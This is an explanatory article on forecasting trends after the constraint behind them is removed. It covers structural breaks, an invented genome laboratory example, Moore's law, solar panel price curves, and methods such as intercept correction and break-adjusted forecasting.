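# Forecasting a trend after the constraint behind it is removed

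## Trends, constraints and what can happen when a constraint goes

Trend forecasting estimates the future values of a quantity from the pattern of its past values. It works best when the quantity has grown or shrunk by about the same percentage every year for a long time, as many measures of technology and economic output have. The rate is often steady because one scarce input, such as a machine or a rare skill, limits the pace of everything else. When that input becomes cheap or plentiful, the forecaster has a long record from before the change and little or nothing from after it, and must decide how much to rely on the old record.

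### The straight line on a logarithmic scale

The simplest forecast is an extrapolation, which continues the pattern of past data. For a quantity with steady percentage growth, the forecaster usually takes logarithms first. Growth of 20 percent a year multiplies the quantity by 1.2 each year, and because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, it adds the same amount to the logarithm each year. The curve becomes a straight line:

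log y = a + bt

Here y is the quantity, t is time in years, a is the logarithm of the starting value and b is the slope. Duke University's *The logarithm transformation*, a teaching page on forecasting, explains that one can read a small slope directly as a growth rate, because growth of 5 percent adds about 0.05 to the natural logarithm. In the page's example, the logarithm of car sales rises from about 1.5 to about 4.0 over 25 years, or 0.1 a year, which means annual growth of roughly 10 percent. At higher rates the slope falls further below the growth rate, so 20 percent growth gives a slope of 0.182.

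American output per person is a well-known trend of this kind. It has grown at close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023), which reproduces a chart by the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995) had already documented few large, lasting changes in the American growth rate over a century.

An extrapolation also depends on the forecast origin and the estimation window. The forecast origin is the date from which the forecast is made, using only the data available then. The estimation window is the period of past data used to fit the line. A window that spans a major change mixes data from before and after it, and a very short window may contain mostly noise.

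### Constraints and breaks

A fitted line describes growth without explaining it. Explaining it requires knowing the mechanism, which is the causal process that produces the trend, and especially the binding constraint, which is the input or rule that currently sets the pace. Only loosening this constraint changes the outcome. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) uses this idea to help governments choose among many possible reforms. It assigns each obstacle a number, λ, that measures the direct gain from loosening it slightly, and advises starting where λ is largest.

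The size of an obstacle is a poor guide to its λ. Abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do almost nothing for growth if firms have little wish to invest. Loosening the wrong constraint can even do harm. If a tariff already overprotects the makers of a finished product, cheaper imported parts make that industry still more profitable and may leave the country as a whole worse off.

Relief is an event in the world, the removal or large loosening of a constraint. A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the series. For a straight line, this means a change in a or b. Relief need not produce a break, and a war or a crash can produce one without relief. A level shift is a break that moves the line up or down once, after which it grows at its old rate. A slope change is a break that permanently changes the rate. Perron (1989), in *The Great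 Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, found both in American economic data, where the 1929 crash was a sudden change of level and the 1973 oil shock was a change of slope.

A regime is a period during which the parameters stay the same, so m breaks divide a series into m + 1 regimes, in the notation of Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. Their set-up also allows some parameters to change at a break while others carry on. One equation can hold both a level shift and a slope change. In the form that *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* uses, written here for the logarithm of y, it is

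log y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where T is the date of the break and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The coefficient c gives the size of the jump, and d gives the change in slope.

### A laboratory with two capacities

Take an invented laboratory that reads genomes. Machines first sequence the DNA, which turns it into digital data, and then staff and computers analyse the data. The laboratory can sequence 100 genomes a week, and this capacity grows 20 percent a year. It can analyse 300 a week, and that capacity grows 10 percent a year. A genome counts as output only after both stages, so weekly output is the smaller of the two capacities:

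output = min(100 × 1.2ᵗ, 300 × 1.1ᵗ)

At the start, output is 100 genomes a week and grows at 20 percent a year. Sequencing is the binding constraint. Each extra unit of sequencing capacity yields one more genome, but extra analysis capacity yields none because two thirds of the existing analysis capacity is idle.

New machines then raise sequencing capacity tenfold overnight, to 1,000. Output jumps to 300, where analysis becomes the constraint, so only the first 200 of the 900 new units of capacity raise output. Output then grows as fast as analysis does, at 10 percent a year, half its old rate. In the equation above, the jump c is 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) and the change in slope d is −0.087.

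A forecaster who has only the output record might extend the old line, or assume that the old growth rate continues from the new level after the jump, but both forecasts fail.

| Years after relief | Actual output | Old line continued | Jump, then old growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 120 | 360 |
| 5 | 483 | 249 | 746 |
| 10 | 778 | 619 | 1,858 |
| 20 | 2,018 | 3,834 | 11,501 |

The old line is too low by nearly half after five years and far too high after twenty. It crosses actual output in between, so someone checking it in year 12 or 13 would find it almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. The other forecast is too high from the first year and more than five times too high by the twentieth. Extending the jump itself is even worse. A forecaster who has just watched output triple and takes that as the new pace will expect 900 a week the following year, when the actual figure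 is 330.

Even without the new machines, the old trend would have ended after about twelve and a half years. Sequencing would then have caught up with analysis, at roughly 1,000 genomes a week, and growth would have slowed to 10 percent. From that date on, the laboratory produces exactly what it would have produced with its old machines, so the new machines increase output only until then, even though they remove the sequencing constraint permanently.

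Real production is rarely as strict as a minimum of two numbers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a softer rule, in which output Y depends on the amounts Yᵢ of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. As σ falls towards zero, the formula turns into the minimum. At any value below one, total output can be no larger than the output of the scarcest task, even if every other task is infinitely abundant. With σ at one half, output still jumps when the new machines arrive and growth still slows, but the slowdown is more gradual than with the minimum. The laboratory's output goes from 75 to 231, and its growth drops from about 17 percent a year to about 12, then drifts down towards 10.

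By the same rule, an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software makes up about 2 percent of its output, according to a slide presentation from Stanford University (2026). Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computer users now have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

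Real sequencing laboratories experienced something close to the invented case. *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing* recounts that towards the end of the Human Genome Project, instruments began to work faster than samples could be prepared, and that later machines moved the limit to sample preparation and data analysis. The limit has kept moving since. *GRAINS* (Mansouri Ghiasi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that, within analysis, the delay from moving data out of storage matters more as engineers remove the other delays.

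### The possible outcomes

Changing one number in the laboratory changes the outcome. The table shows five outcomes, all starting from an output of 100 a week.

| Outcome | What differs from the original example | Output just after relief | Growth at first | Output after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | The tenfold rise comes in analysis instead of sequencing | 100 | 20% | 249 |
| Level shift | Analysis capacity grows 20% a year | 300 | 20% | 746 |
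| Steeper slope | Analysis capacity grows 30% a year | 300 | 30% | 1,114 |
| Flatter slope | Nothing | 300 | 10% | 483 |
| Return to an older line | A breakdown had cut output from 150 to 100, and relief is the repair | 150 | 20% | 373 |

West Germany after 1945 is the textbook case of a return to trend. At the end of the war, its output per worker was less than a third of the prewar level, and the economy then converged back to its long-run growth path, as *Using the Solow Growth Model* describes.

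Outcomes can also pass through stages. In the standard economic model of growth through saving and investment, a permanent rise in the saving rate speeds up growth only while capital is building up. Growth then returns to its old rate on a higher trend line. *The Solow Growth Model* (2025), a set of lecture slides, calls this a level effect. An observer during the build-up would see a steeper slope and could easily mistake it for a lasting one.

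Epidemiologists who study how new health policies affect rates of illness allow for such stages explicitly. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, draw six possible responses: a change of level, a change of slope, both together, a slope change that starts after a lag, a level change that fades, and a temporary slope change that results in a change of level. They advise researchers to choose a shape in advance, based on what is known about the mechanism, because picking whichever best fits the outcome data makes them more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect.

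Their worked example is Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute danger of passive smoking to the heart disappears soon after exposure stops, so the researchers assumed an immediate change in the level of hospital admissions for acute coronary events. They estimated a fall of 11 percent. A model of the ban's effect on lung cancer would have needed to include a long and uncertain delay.

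### Why past data cannot choose among them

In the first four rows of the table, the laboratory's weekly output is identical throughout the previous ten years. Spare capacity doesn't affect output, so nobody can use statistics to work out from the output record whether the analysts could have handled 300 genomes or 3,000, or how fast their capacity was growing. Someone has to measure their capacity directly.

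*Robust Forecasting* (2020) considers a break at the forecast origin itself, which is hard to handle for a similar reason, because no later observations exist that could reveal it. Once new data arrive, they help some methods sooner than others. *SynForecast* (2026) describes an experiment with 300 artificial monthly series, each in two versions that are identical up to the date of a single level shift. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions. A method that repeats the latest seasonal pattern lost accuracy only if the break fell within the last season. A method that fits the whole history lost a little accuracy for any break six or more months back. A neural network that used only the latest 18 months was barely affected by breaks before that window, but did badly with breaks inside it. A pure slope change should be harder to detect early than these level shifts, because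 the old and new lines start from the same point.

### Four views and where they part

Forecasters have approached this problem in four ways. Some keep the long-run trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for 53 technologies, modelling each one's cost as a steady average decline plus random shocks that accumulate. Others use only the data from after the break, arguing that earlier data do not help if they describe conditions that no longer hold. A third group builds possible breaks into the forecast beforehand, so that its range already allows for changes nobody can yet see. A fourth group argues for modelling the mechanism, which in the laboratory means measuring both capacities and taking the smaller.

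Only the fourth view gives the right forecast for the laboratory on the day the machines arrive. Restarting also gives the right forecast, but only after a few years of data. The example favors the fourth view, though, because the laboratory has just two capacities and somebody has measured both.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Restarting is useful only if the forecaster can see the break in time, and tests for breaks need observations from after the suspected break. It also matters whether the removed constraint was binding. If the tenfold rise had come in analysis, keeping the old line would have been correct for decades, and a forecaster who threw away the old data would have lost information without gaining anything.

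The views also differ on the shape of the response, how long it takes, and which constraint binds next. A level shift and a flatter slope both give 300 genomes a week on the first day, but five years later the level shift gives 746 and the flatter slope 483. If the new machines stay in crates for two years, the record for those years looks as if nothing changed. In the steeper case, output grows 30 percent a year for about fifteen years, until analysis catches up with the new sequencing machines and growth falls back to 20 percent.

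## The case for keeping the long-run trend

A real technology that has improved for forty years has usually had many constraints removed, not just one like the invented laboratory. Since the 1970s, chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Along the way they ran into limits on wiring, insulation and the light that prints the circuit patterns. They replaced aluminum wires with copper in the late 1990s, changed a key insulating material in 2007 and began printing with extreme ultraviolet light around 2019. Each step removed a constraint, yet the long-run trend shows no obvious bend at any of them. On this view, the trend's average rate already includes the effect of removing constraints, so removing one more continues the trend rather than changing its rate.

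The argument holds only if the new relief is roughly the usual size. To judge that, a forecaster needs to know how much the trend normally varies.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If yₜ is the logarithm of unit cost in year t, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock nₜ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest cost plus τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes.

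Around a fitted line, a shock lasts one year before the cost returns to the line, but in a random walk every shock is permanent, so the forecaster keeps the old rate and starts from today's value. That makes the method fairly robust to a level shift, although a jump of c still adds c/m to the estimated yearly change in a window of m years. The laboratory's jump of 1.10 would add 0.11 to a slope of 0.18 in a ten-year window, but only 0.03 in a 33-year window. A slope change distorts the forecast more, because the estimate adjusts only as the old years drop out of the window.

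The expected squared error of the forecast is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second comes from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. Twenty years ahead, the typical error is 10K for a forecast based on five yearly changes and 5.7K for one based on 33. Even with unlimited data, it would be 4.5K. For solar panels, K is about 0.15, so an error of 5.7K means the forecast is off by a factor of 2.3.

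K also gives a rough test of whether a relief is ordinary. In a series with a K of 0.15, a jump of 1.10 is more than seven standard deviations, which is good reason to doubt that past reliefs are a guide to this one.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what happened. Of 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. They made 6,391 forecasts, each from only six years of data, up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks in neighboring years tend to go in the same direction. Once the model allowed for this, it also matched the spread of the errors. Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than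 forecast.

The most relevant result is that forecast errors shrank as the estimation window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they would have if the drift had never changed. If the trends had broken often and badly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some of the series do contain clear breaks, and the forecasts worked reasonably well anyway. But this result is an average over many technologies, about three quarters of them chemicals, at dates that were not necessarily special. It is therefore weaker evidence about a date when the forecaster knows that a large constraint has just been removed.

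### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the best-known success of this approach, and also a warning about it. For three decades, transistors got faster as they got smaller because of Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V its voltage and f how often it switches. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor of k, C and V both fall by k, while f can rise by k. Each transistor then uses k² times less power. Since k² times as many fit into the same area, the chip gets no hotter.

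In the mid-2000s this stopped working. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrink and speedup multiply the heat per square millimeter by k². Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors but stopped raising clock speeds, and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

The table extends two trends that run from the first Intel microprocessor, in 1971, to a Pentium 4 from 2004. The 2021 transistor count is for Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip that includes a graphics processor.

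| | 1971 | 2004 | Old trend continued to 2021 | Actual in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2,300 | 125 million | 34 billion | 57 billion |
| Clock speed | 0.74 MHz | 3,800 MHz | 310,000 MHz | about 5,000 MHz |

By 2004, transistor counts and clock speed had both grown fast for 33 years, and it was impossible to tell from the past data alone which trend was safer to extend. The forecast for transistors turned out, if anything, too low, while the forecast for clock speed was about sixty times too high. Advice to keep the long-run trend therefore needs to specify which trend. People often quoted Moore's law as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months, which depended on voltage as well as transistor size.

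### Trends in time and trends in experience

A forecaster must also choose what to measure progress against. The random walk uses the calendar. An experience curve uses cumulative output, Z, on the theory that producers learn by producing:

cost = c₀Z⁻ᵇ

Each doubling of cumulative output Z multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate, and in 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found a rate of about 20 percent for airplanes. If output grows steadily at rate g, cumulative output eventually grows at g too, and the logarithm of cost falls by bg a year. This is a straight line in time, so forecasting from time and forecasting from cumulative output give the same result until g changes.

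Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared experience curves with time trends on 51 technologies. For solar panels, the experience exponent b was 0.38 and the logarithm of cumulative output grew by 0.318 a year. Together these give a yearly fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of price, matching the price record. Across all 51 technologies, forecasts from experience curves were only slightly better than those from time trends, even though the experience curves used the true future output. Cumulative output adds up production over many years, which smooths out booms and slumps, so it grows at a nearly steady rate.

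Solar shipments may now offer a test of whether prices fall with cumulative production or with time. ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap, puts shipments at 706 gigawatts in 2025, against 703 the year before. If annual shipments stayed flat for ten years, cumulative shipments would slightly more than triple, and prices would fall by about 40 percent at the roadmap's learning rate of 26 percent. A steady time trend of 10 percent a year implies a fall of 63 percent over the same period.

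Separating the two causes requires a period when output did not grow smoothly and falling prices were not themselves driving demand. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. Battlefield needs determined demand, and output rose sharply, leveled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943, and the hours of work per vehicle kept falling after monthly output had dropped.

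Lafond and colleagues model the monthly fall in the logarithm of cost as a fixed amount plus a multiple of the growth in cumulative output, which is their measure of experience. The fixed part accounted for 33 percent of the decline in 152 series on labor per unit, mainly for aircraft. It accounted for 60 percent of the decline in the unit costs of 523 products and 54 percent in price indices of military contracts. The contract result is fragile because the effect of experience disappears when each branch of the War Department has its own time trend. They conclude that time and experience mattered about equally on average, with large differences between products.

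An even split would put the right forecast between those of the two methods. Suppose a technology's cost falls 10 percent a year, and removing the constraint doubles the growth of cumulative output. The time trend still predicts a fall of about 10 percent a year, while the experience curve predicts about 20. The wartime average suggests about 15.

### The solar silicon shortage

Solar panel makers also faced a constraint that tightened and then went away. Germany greatly increased its solar subsidies in 2004, and the supply of purified silicon, the main material in most panels, could not keep up. The spot price of silicon rose from $24 a kilogram in 2003 to $400 by 2007, according to MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008), though panel makers bought most of their silicon on contract. Silicon made up as much as a third of a panel's cost.

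When solar panel prices stopped falling, governments had to decide whether rising costs in the technologies they subsidized were a temporary disturbance or the sign of a dead end, as Nemet (2008) explained in *Interpreting Interim Deviations from Cost Projections for Publicly Supported Energy Technologies*. There was already evidence from silicon factories that the pressure on prices would ease. PV Tech's *Polysilicon pricing to begin ‘precipitous plunge’ in 2009, says iSuppli report* reported a forecast that silicon production would more than triple between 2008 and 2010.

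Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists yearly prices and capacities, which can be used to check what happened next. An experience curve drawn through the figures for 1980 and 2003, before the shortage, has a learning rate of 21 percent. The table extends this curve using the world's actual installed capacity, with prices per watt in 2021 dollars.

| Year | Actual price | Price on the old curve | Difference |
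|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $4.76 | $4.76 | none |
| 2005 | $4.15 | $3.74 | +11% |
| 2008 | $4.15 | $2.52 | +65% |
| 2011 | $1.77 | $1.47 | +20% |
| 2012 | $0.95 | $1.31 | −27% |
| 2013 | $0.73 | $1.19 | −38% |
| 2022 | $0.26 | $0.60 | −57% |

Prices returned to the old curve, fell below it in 2012 and kept moving further below it. The series combines several sources, with changes in 2004 and 2010 according to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), so small differences near those years mean little. The later gap is too large for these changes to explain. The actual 2022 price is 44 percent below even a steeper curve that starts in 1976 instead of 1980.

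A glut caused part of the plunge. Reichelstein and Sahoo (2015), in *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*, used the accounts of ten manufacturers to estimate the price that would cover their long-run costs. At the end of 2012 that price was $1.19 a watt, while panels sold for about $0.80. But costs were also falling faster than before. Materials, labor and factory overhead together fell by 26 percent per doubling of output, compared with 20 percent on the old price curve. Reichelstein and Sahoo expected prices to settle at about $0.70 in 2017 if the world went on adding 40 gigawatts a year. It added about 95 gigawatts in 2017, and the price that year was $0.49.

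The starting year affects how much steeper the new slope is. ITRPV gives a learning rate of 40.8 percent since 2006, compared with 26.0 percent since 1976, but 2006 was a shortage year with inflated prices. The Gapminder figures give 30 percent between 2013 and 2022.

Even during the shortage, the older trends were a better guide to later prices than the most recent years were. Prices barely moved from 2004 to 2008, so a forecaster in 2008 who used only those years would have expected a price of about $4.20 in 2013. Continuing the 1980–2003 time trend gives $2.08, and the experience curve gives $1.19 if the forecaster also foresaw the boom in installations. The actual price was $0.73. The experience curve did better than the time trend because g, the annual growth in the logarithm of cumulative capacity, rose from 0.24 before 2003 to 0.41 in the following decade.

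Farmer and Lafond forecast from 2013 that solar prices would fall about 10 percent a year. Applied to the Gapminder price for 2013, that rate gives $0.30 for 2022, close to the actual $0.26. After another glut, the price was $0.09 by the end of 2025, according to ITRPV, compared with $0.22 at the forecast rate. Even this price is within the 95 percent range given by their error formula, which at twelve years is about a factor of five in either direction. That range reflects the real uncertainty, but it is too wide to be much help to a buyer or a government making plans.

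### Trends that did not survive

Tests on published curves may make extrapolation look safer than it is, because people collect data on technologies that improve, and a trend that ended early leaves a short record that is seldom published. Farmer and Lafond gathered whatever series they could find in the literature, then dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They applied that filter to each full record, including the years that the hindcasts forecast, so a technology that improved for a while and then stalled could drop out of the test. In their study of experience curves, Lafond and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample is not representative.

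One check discarded a random half of the technologies, 10,000 times. The growth of the errors hardly changed, which shows that the result did not depend on a few series. The check does not answer the objection, because every series had been selected in the same way.

A better reply is that forecasters, too, consult only trends that have lasted. Someone deciding whether to extend a thirty-year trend needs to know how often such trends fail in the next ten or twenty years, not how many others failed in their fifth. The hindcasts provide little evidence on this, because fewer than a third of the technologies have records long enough for windows beyond 16 years, and only five allow a window of 35. The data also cover costs almost exclusively, so they omit the stall in clock speeds, the most famous failure of a long trend in computing.

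Expert judgment, the alternative to extrapolation, may be worse. Farmer and Lafond point out that expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Still, forecasts based on a long window adjust slowly to a real break in the trend. Ten years after clock speeds stopped rising, a forecaster averaging over 33 years would still have expected them to grow at roughly 70 percent of the old rate, while one using only the last five years would have expected almost no growth.

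## The case for restarting from the data after the break

Economic forecasters have often kept expecting an old trend long after it ended. Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle, who have studied this mistake in many papers, argue that most serious forecast failures come from shifts in the mean or trend of a series. A forecast failure, in their sense, is a set of errors much larger than the model's fit to past data would suggest. They advise adjusting the forecast to the newest data as soon as such errors appear, without waiting to learn the cause.

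### Why a model keeps missing in the same direction

A model can leave out important causes and still forecast about as well as it fitted the past. Suppose a model of economic growth leaves out the weather. The model's constant already includes the weather's average effect, and its past errors include the good and bad years, so future errors should be no larger than past ones. If growth becomes more sensitive to the weather, the errors widen but still fall on both sides of zero. A drop in average growth does more damage because forecasts then stay too high on average, even if the model described the economy perfectly until the change.

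Many economic models make this worse by pulling every forecast back towards an old average. A simple version is

forecast growth = μ + ρ(g − μ)

where g is the latest growth rate, μ is the long-run average and ρ is the share of any deviation that carries over to the next year. Suppose μ is 2 percent, ρ is one half, and average growth drops permanently to 0.5 percent. From there the model forecasts 1.25 percent for the next year, 1.63 for the year after and 1.81 for the third. The errors approach 1.5 points, the full size of the drop. A year later growth is still 0.5 percent, and the model produces the same climb again.

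Forecasts of British productivity followed this pattern after the 2008 financial crisis. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, examine the record of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has made the government's official forecasts since 2010. Its forecasts of output per hour, up to five years ahead, were persistently well above the actual figures, as if growth were about to return to its pre-crisis rate. The errors mattered because the government uses these forecasts to judge whether its budget plans meet its own limits on borrowing and debt. Castle and colleagues blame the model's built-in return to the old trend. But OBR staff also adjust the model's results by judgment, so they may have expected a recovery too.

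### Correcting the forecast

An intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the example, the model forecast growth of 1.25 percent and actual growth was 0.5 percent, an error of −0.75. Adding −0.75 to the next forecast of 1.25 gives 0.5, which is right.

Forecasters made such adjustments for decades before anyone explained why they helped, and critics called them "con adjustments". According to *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026), Hendry was once one of these critics. At a Federal Reserve meeting, he questioned why anyone would adjust the forecasts of a good model. He changed his mind after advising a parliamentary committee in 1991, and he and Clements worked out a theory of the adjustments.

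Differencing gives the same result by removing μ altogether. Subtracting last year's version of the equation from this year's cancels the constant and leaves

forecast growth = g + ρ(g − g₋₁)

where g₋₁ is growth in the year before the latest one. After two years at 0.5 percent, the forecast is 0.5 percent. This is algebraically the same as adding the model's latest error in full.

Both methods have drawbacks. If nothing has shifted, the latest error was only noise, and adding it to the next forecast doubles the variance of the next error, so the typical error grows by 41 percent. Averaging the last eight errors instead reduces the increase to 6 percent, but four periods after a real shift, this correction has removed only half of the bias.

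Smoothed robust forecasts are one such compromise. For productivity, Castle and colleagues estimate the growth rate from the previous two years. Between 2010 and early 2020, their forecasts were substantially more accurate than the OBR's beyond about five quarters ahead. When the researchers extended the comparison to 2025, the two sets of forecasts were about equally accurate up to ten quarters ahead, and the smoothed forecasts were increasingly more accurate after that. The comparison is fair to the OBR because it uses the productivity figures available at each date. But the method dates from 2022, when the long slowdown was already well known, and the comparison covers a single episode in which the old growth rate never returned.

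### What one error reveals, and what two reveal

If the trend itself has changed, correcting the forecast's level leaves its slope wrong, so the forecast starts at the right level and then moves away from the data. Castle, Doornik and Hendry therefore use the first few forecast errors to work out what kind of change has happened.

The forecaster starts with a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the series. When a forecast misses badly, the forecaster adds an impulse indicator, a variable that equals 1 in that period and 0 in all others. The indicator absorbs the whole error, so the observation does not change the fitted line, and the next forecast extends that line. A single large error could be a measurement mistake, a one-time disturbance, a level shift or the start of a new trend. The forecaster can use the next errors to distinguish these cases, as the table shows for a first error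 of 3 units and no noise.

| What happened | First error | Second error | Third error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier or measurement mistake | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slope change | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Log-linear trend, steep at first and then flatter | 3 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Jump followed by a flatter slope, as in the invented laboratory | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Real errors contain noise, so the forecaster formally tests whether a step or a new trend can replace the impulse indicators. If the indicators add nothing significant once the new variable is in the model, that variable accounts for both errors. In the laboratory's case, unless the noise was very small, the first two errors would look like a pure level shift, and the flatter slope would become visible only later.

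Two observations can be enough because the old data already establish the old trend line and the normal size of the noise, leaving only the change to estimate. For a log-linear trend, the change is a single coefficient equal to the first error divided by the logarithm of 2.

To measure how quickly the method works, Castle, Doornik and Hendry simulated 10,000 series, each with 80 observations before a slope change, and tested the new errors at the 1 percent level. If the slope changed by at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, the first error was significant more than 90 percent of the time. If it changed by at least twice that standard deviation, the second error was significant that often. By the fourth or fifth observation, the test easily caught breaks of almost any size. In series without a break, it raised a false alarm about 1 percent of the time.

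When the break was large, estimating the new slope from just one observation after the break gave the best forecasts of the five methods compared. Moderate breaks required two observations. An intercept correction for the latest observation alone did slightly worse than ignoring the break. Fitting a new slope when nothing had changed made the forecasts a little worse, and some of this loss of accuracy remained after four observations.

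This speed depends on the simulated series scattering around a fixed line, so that without a break the errors don't tend to keep the same sign. In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond use for technology costs, one bad year leaves the series on the same side of the old line for years, so a run of errors with the same sign is much weaker evidence of a new trend.

### British inflation from 2021 to 2024

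Castle, Doornik and Hendry tested the method on British consumer prices, which rose at an annual rate of more than 9 percent in late 2022 after the pandemic, supply problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They made forecasts as if they were seeing the data one month at a time. A line fitted up to March 2021, allowing for ten earlier breaks, rose 0.85 percent a year and had a typical monthly error of 0.2 percent. In April 2021 prices were about 0.7 percent above the forecast, and in May they were again well above it. A log-linear trend starting in April accounted for both errors, and three more breaks followed.

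| First large error | New trend | Forecasts run to | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Log-linear, upward | September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October 2021 | Linear, upward, starting in August | March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April 2022 | Log-linear, upward | September 2023 | 0.47% |
| October 2023 | Log-linear, downward | August 2024 | 0.43% (last five months) |

The third forecast is the most impressive because it uses price data only up to May 2022, yet follows annual inflation to its peak and through the first eight monthly falls. Part of this success is arithmetic, since annual inflation compares prices with those of a year earlier and so drops when last year's steep rises enter the comparison, even if prices keep rising. But the forecast price level also had to be about right for 16 months.

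The typical errors in the table make the method look more accurate than it was, because they leave out the large misses that revealed each break. There were seven of these in three years, still far better than the long run of failures that the uncorrected line would have produced. The exercise was also retrospective. For example, Castle, Doornik and Hendry chose August 2021 as the start of the second break by looking at a graph of the errors, and a forecaster working at the time might have chosen differently.

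In October 2023, they estimated a new trend from a single forecast error. They caution that this requires the series to follow an approximately log-linear trend after the break, with no further breaks. If the error came from an outlier, a measurement mistake or a level shift, the new trend could make the forecasts worse, so they normally wait for a second error.

A change of law is more like the removal of a constraint than a surge in energy prices is. *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) applies the same approach to the British demand for money, whose trend broke sharply as a result of the Finance Act of 1984. The paper concludes that two or three periods are enough to detect such a change and begin forecasting from it.

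### How much old data to keep

Restarting, strictly, means estimating everything from the data after the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake even when a break has certainly occurred, because old data reduce the noise in the estimate even though they bias it.

The simplest case is the estimate of an average, such as the average yearly growth that gives a trend its slope. Suppose there are m observations before the break and n after it, the average shifts by d, and the noise has a standard deviation of s. The expected squared error of the estimate is

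full sample: (md/(m + n))² + s²/(m + n)

post-break data alone: s²/n

The first term for the full sample is the squared bias, which arises because a share m/(m + n) of the data comes from the old regime. The table shows the results for 20 old observations, 4 new ones and s = 1. The last two columns assume the forecaster knows the date and size of the break.

| Shift d | Full sample | Post-break data alone | Best single window | Best weighting of all data |
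|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.188 (4 old, 4 new) | 0.136 |
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.250 | 0.240 (1 old, 4 new) | 0.202 |
| 2 | 2.819 | 0.250 | 0.250 (4 new) | 0.235 |

Using the full sample gives a better forecast than using only the four new observations when the shift is half the size of the noise, but a much worse one when the shift equals the noise. Even then, adding one old observation to the four new ones helps slightly. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the break is small, there are few new observations, and the series was less noisy before the break than after it.

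### How large a break must be

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, calculate where the balance tips. If the date of the break is known, the full sample and the post-break data give equally good forecasts when

d = s√(1/m + 1/n)

which is one standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. In the example this is 0.55. For solar panels, whose yearly price changes have a standard deviation of about 0.15, it corresponds to a change in slope of about 8 percentage points a year. Prices that had been falling by 10 percent a year would have to start falling by about 18 percent, or almost stop falling, before four new years alone gave a better estimate than all 24.

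Usually the forecaster also has to estimate the date of the break, and mistakes about it make the post-break forecast worse. Boot and Pick find that, for restarting to improve the forecast, the break must then exceed about 1.2 standard errors if it comes late in the sample and about 3 if it comes early. An early break leaves plenty of new data, but the old data are then a small part of the full sample and do little harm.

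The forecaster has only a noisy estimate of the break, so Boot and Pick turn their threshold into a test. When the date is known, the estimated break must reach 1.96 standard errors to conclude at the 5 percent level that a break exists, and 2.65 to conclude that restarting will improve the forecast. They applied the version for unknown dates to 130 monthly American economic series, using ten years of data at a time. In their simplest model, a standard test found a break in 22 percent of these ten-year windows, while their test found one that mattered for forecasting in 10 percent. With a more detailed model, the figures were 11 and 4 percent. Acting only on the breaks their test found also gave more accurate forecasts on average.

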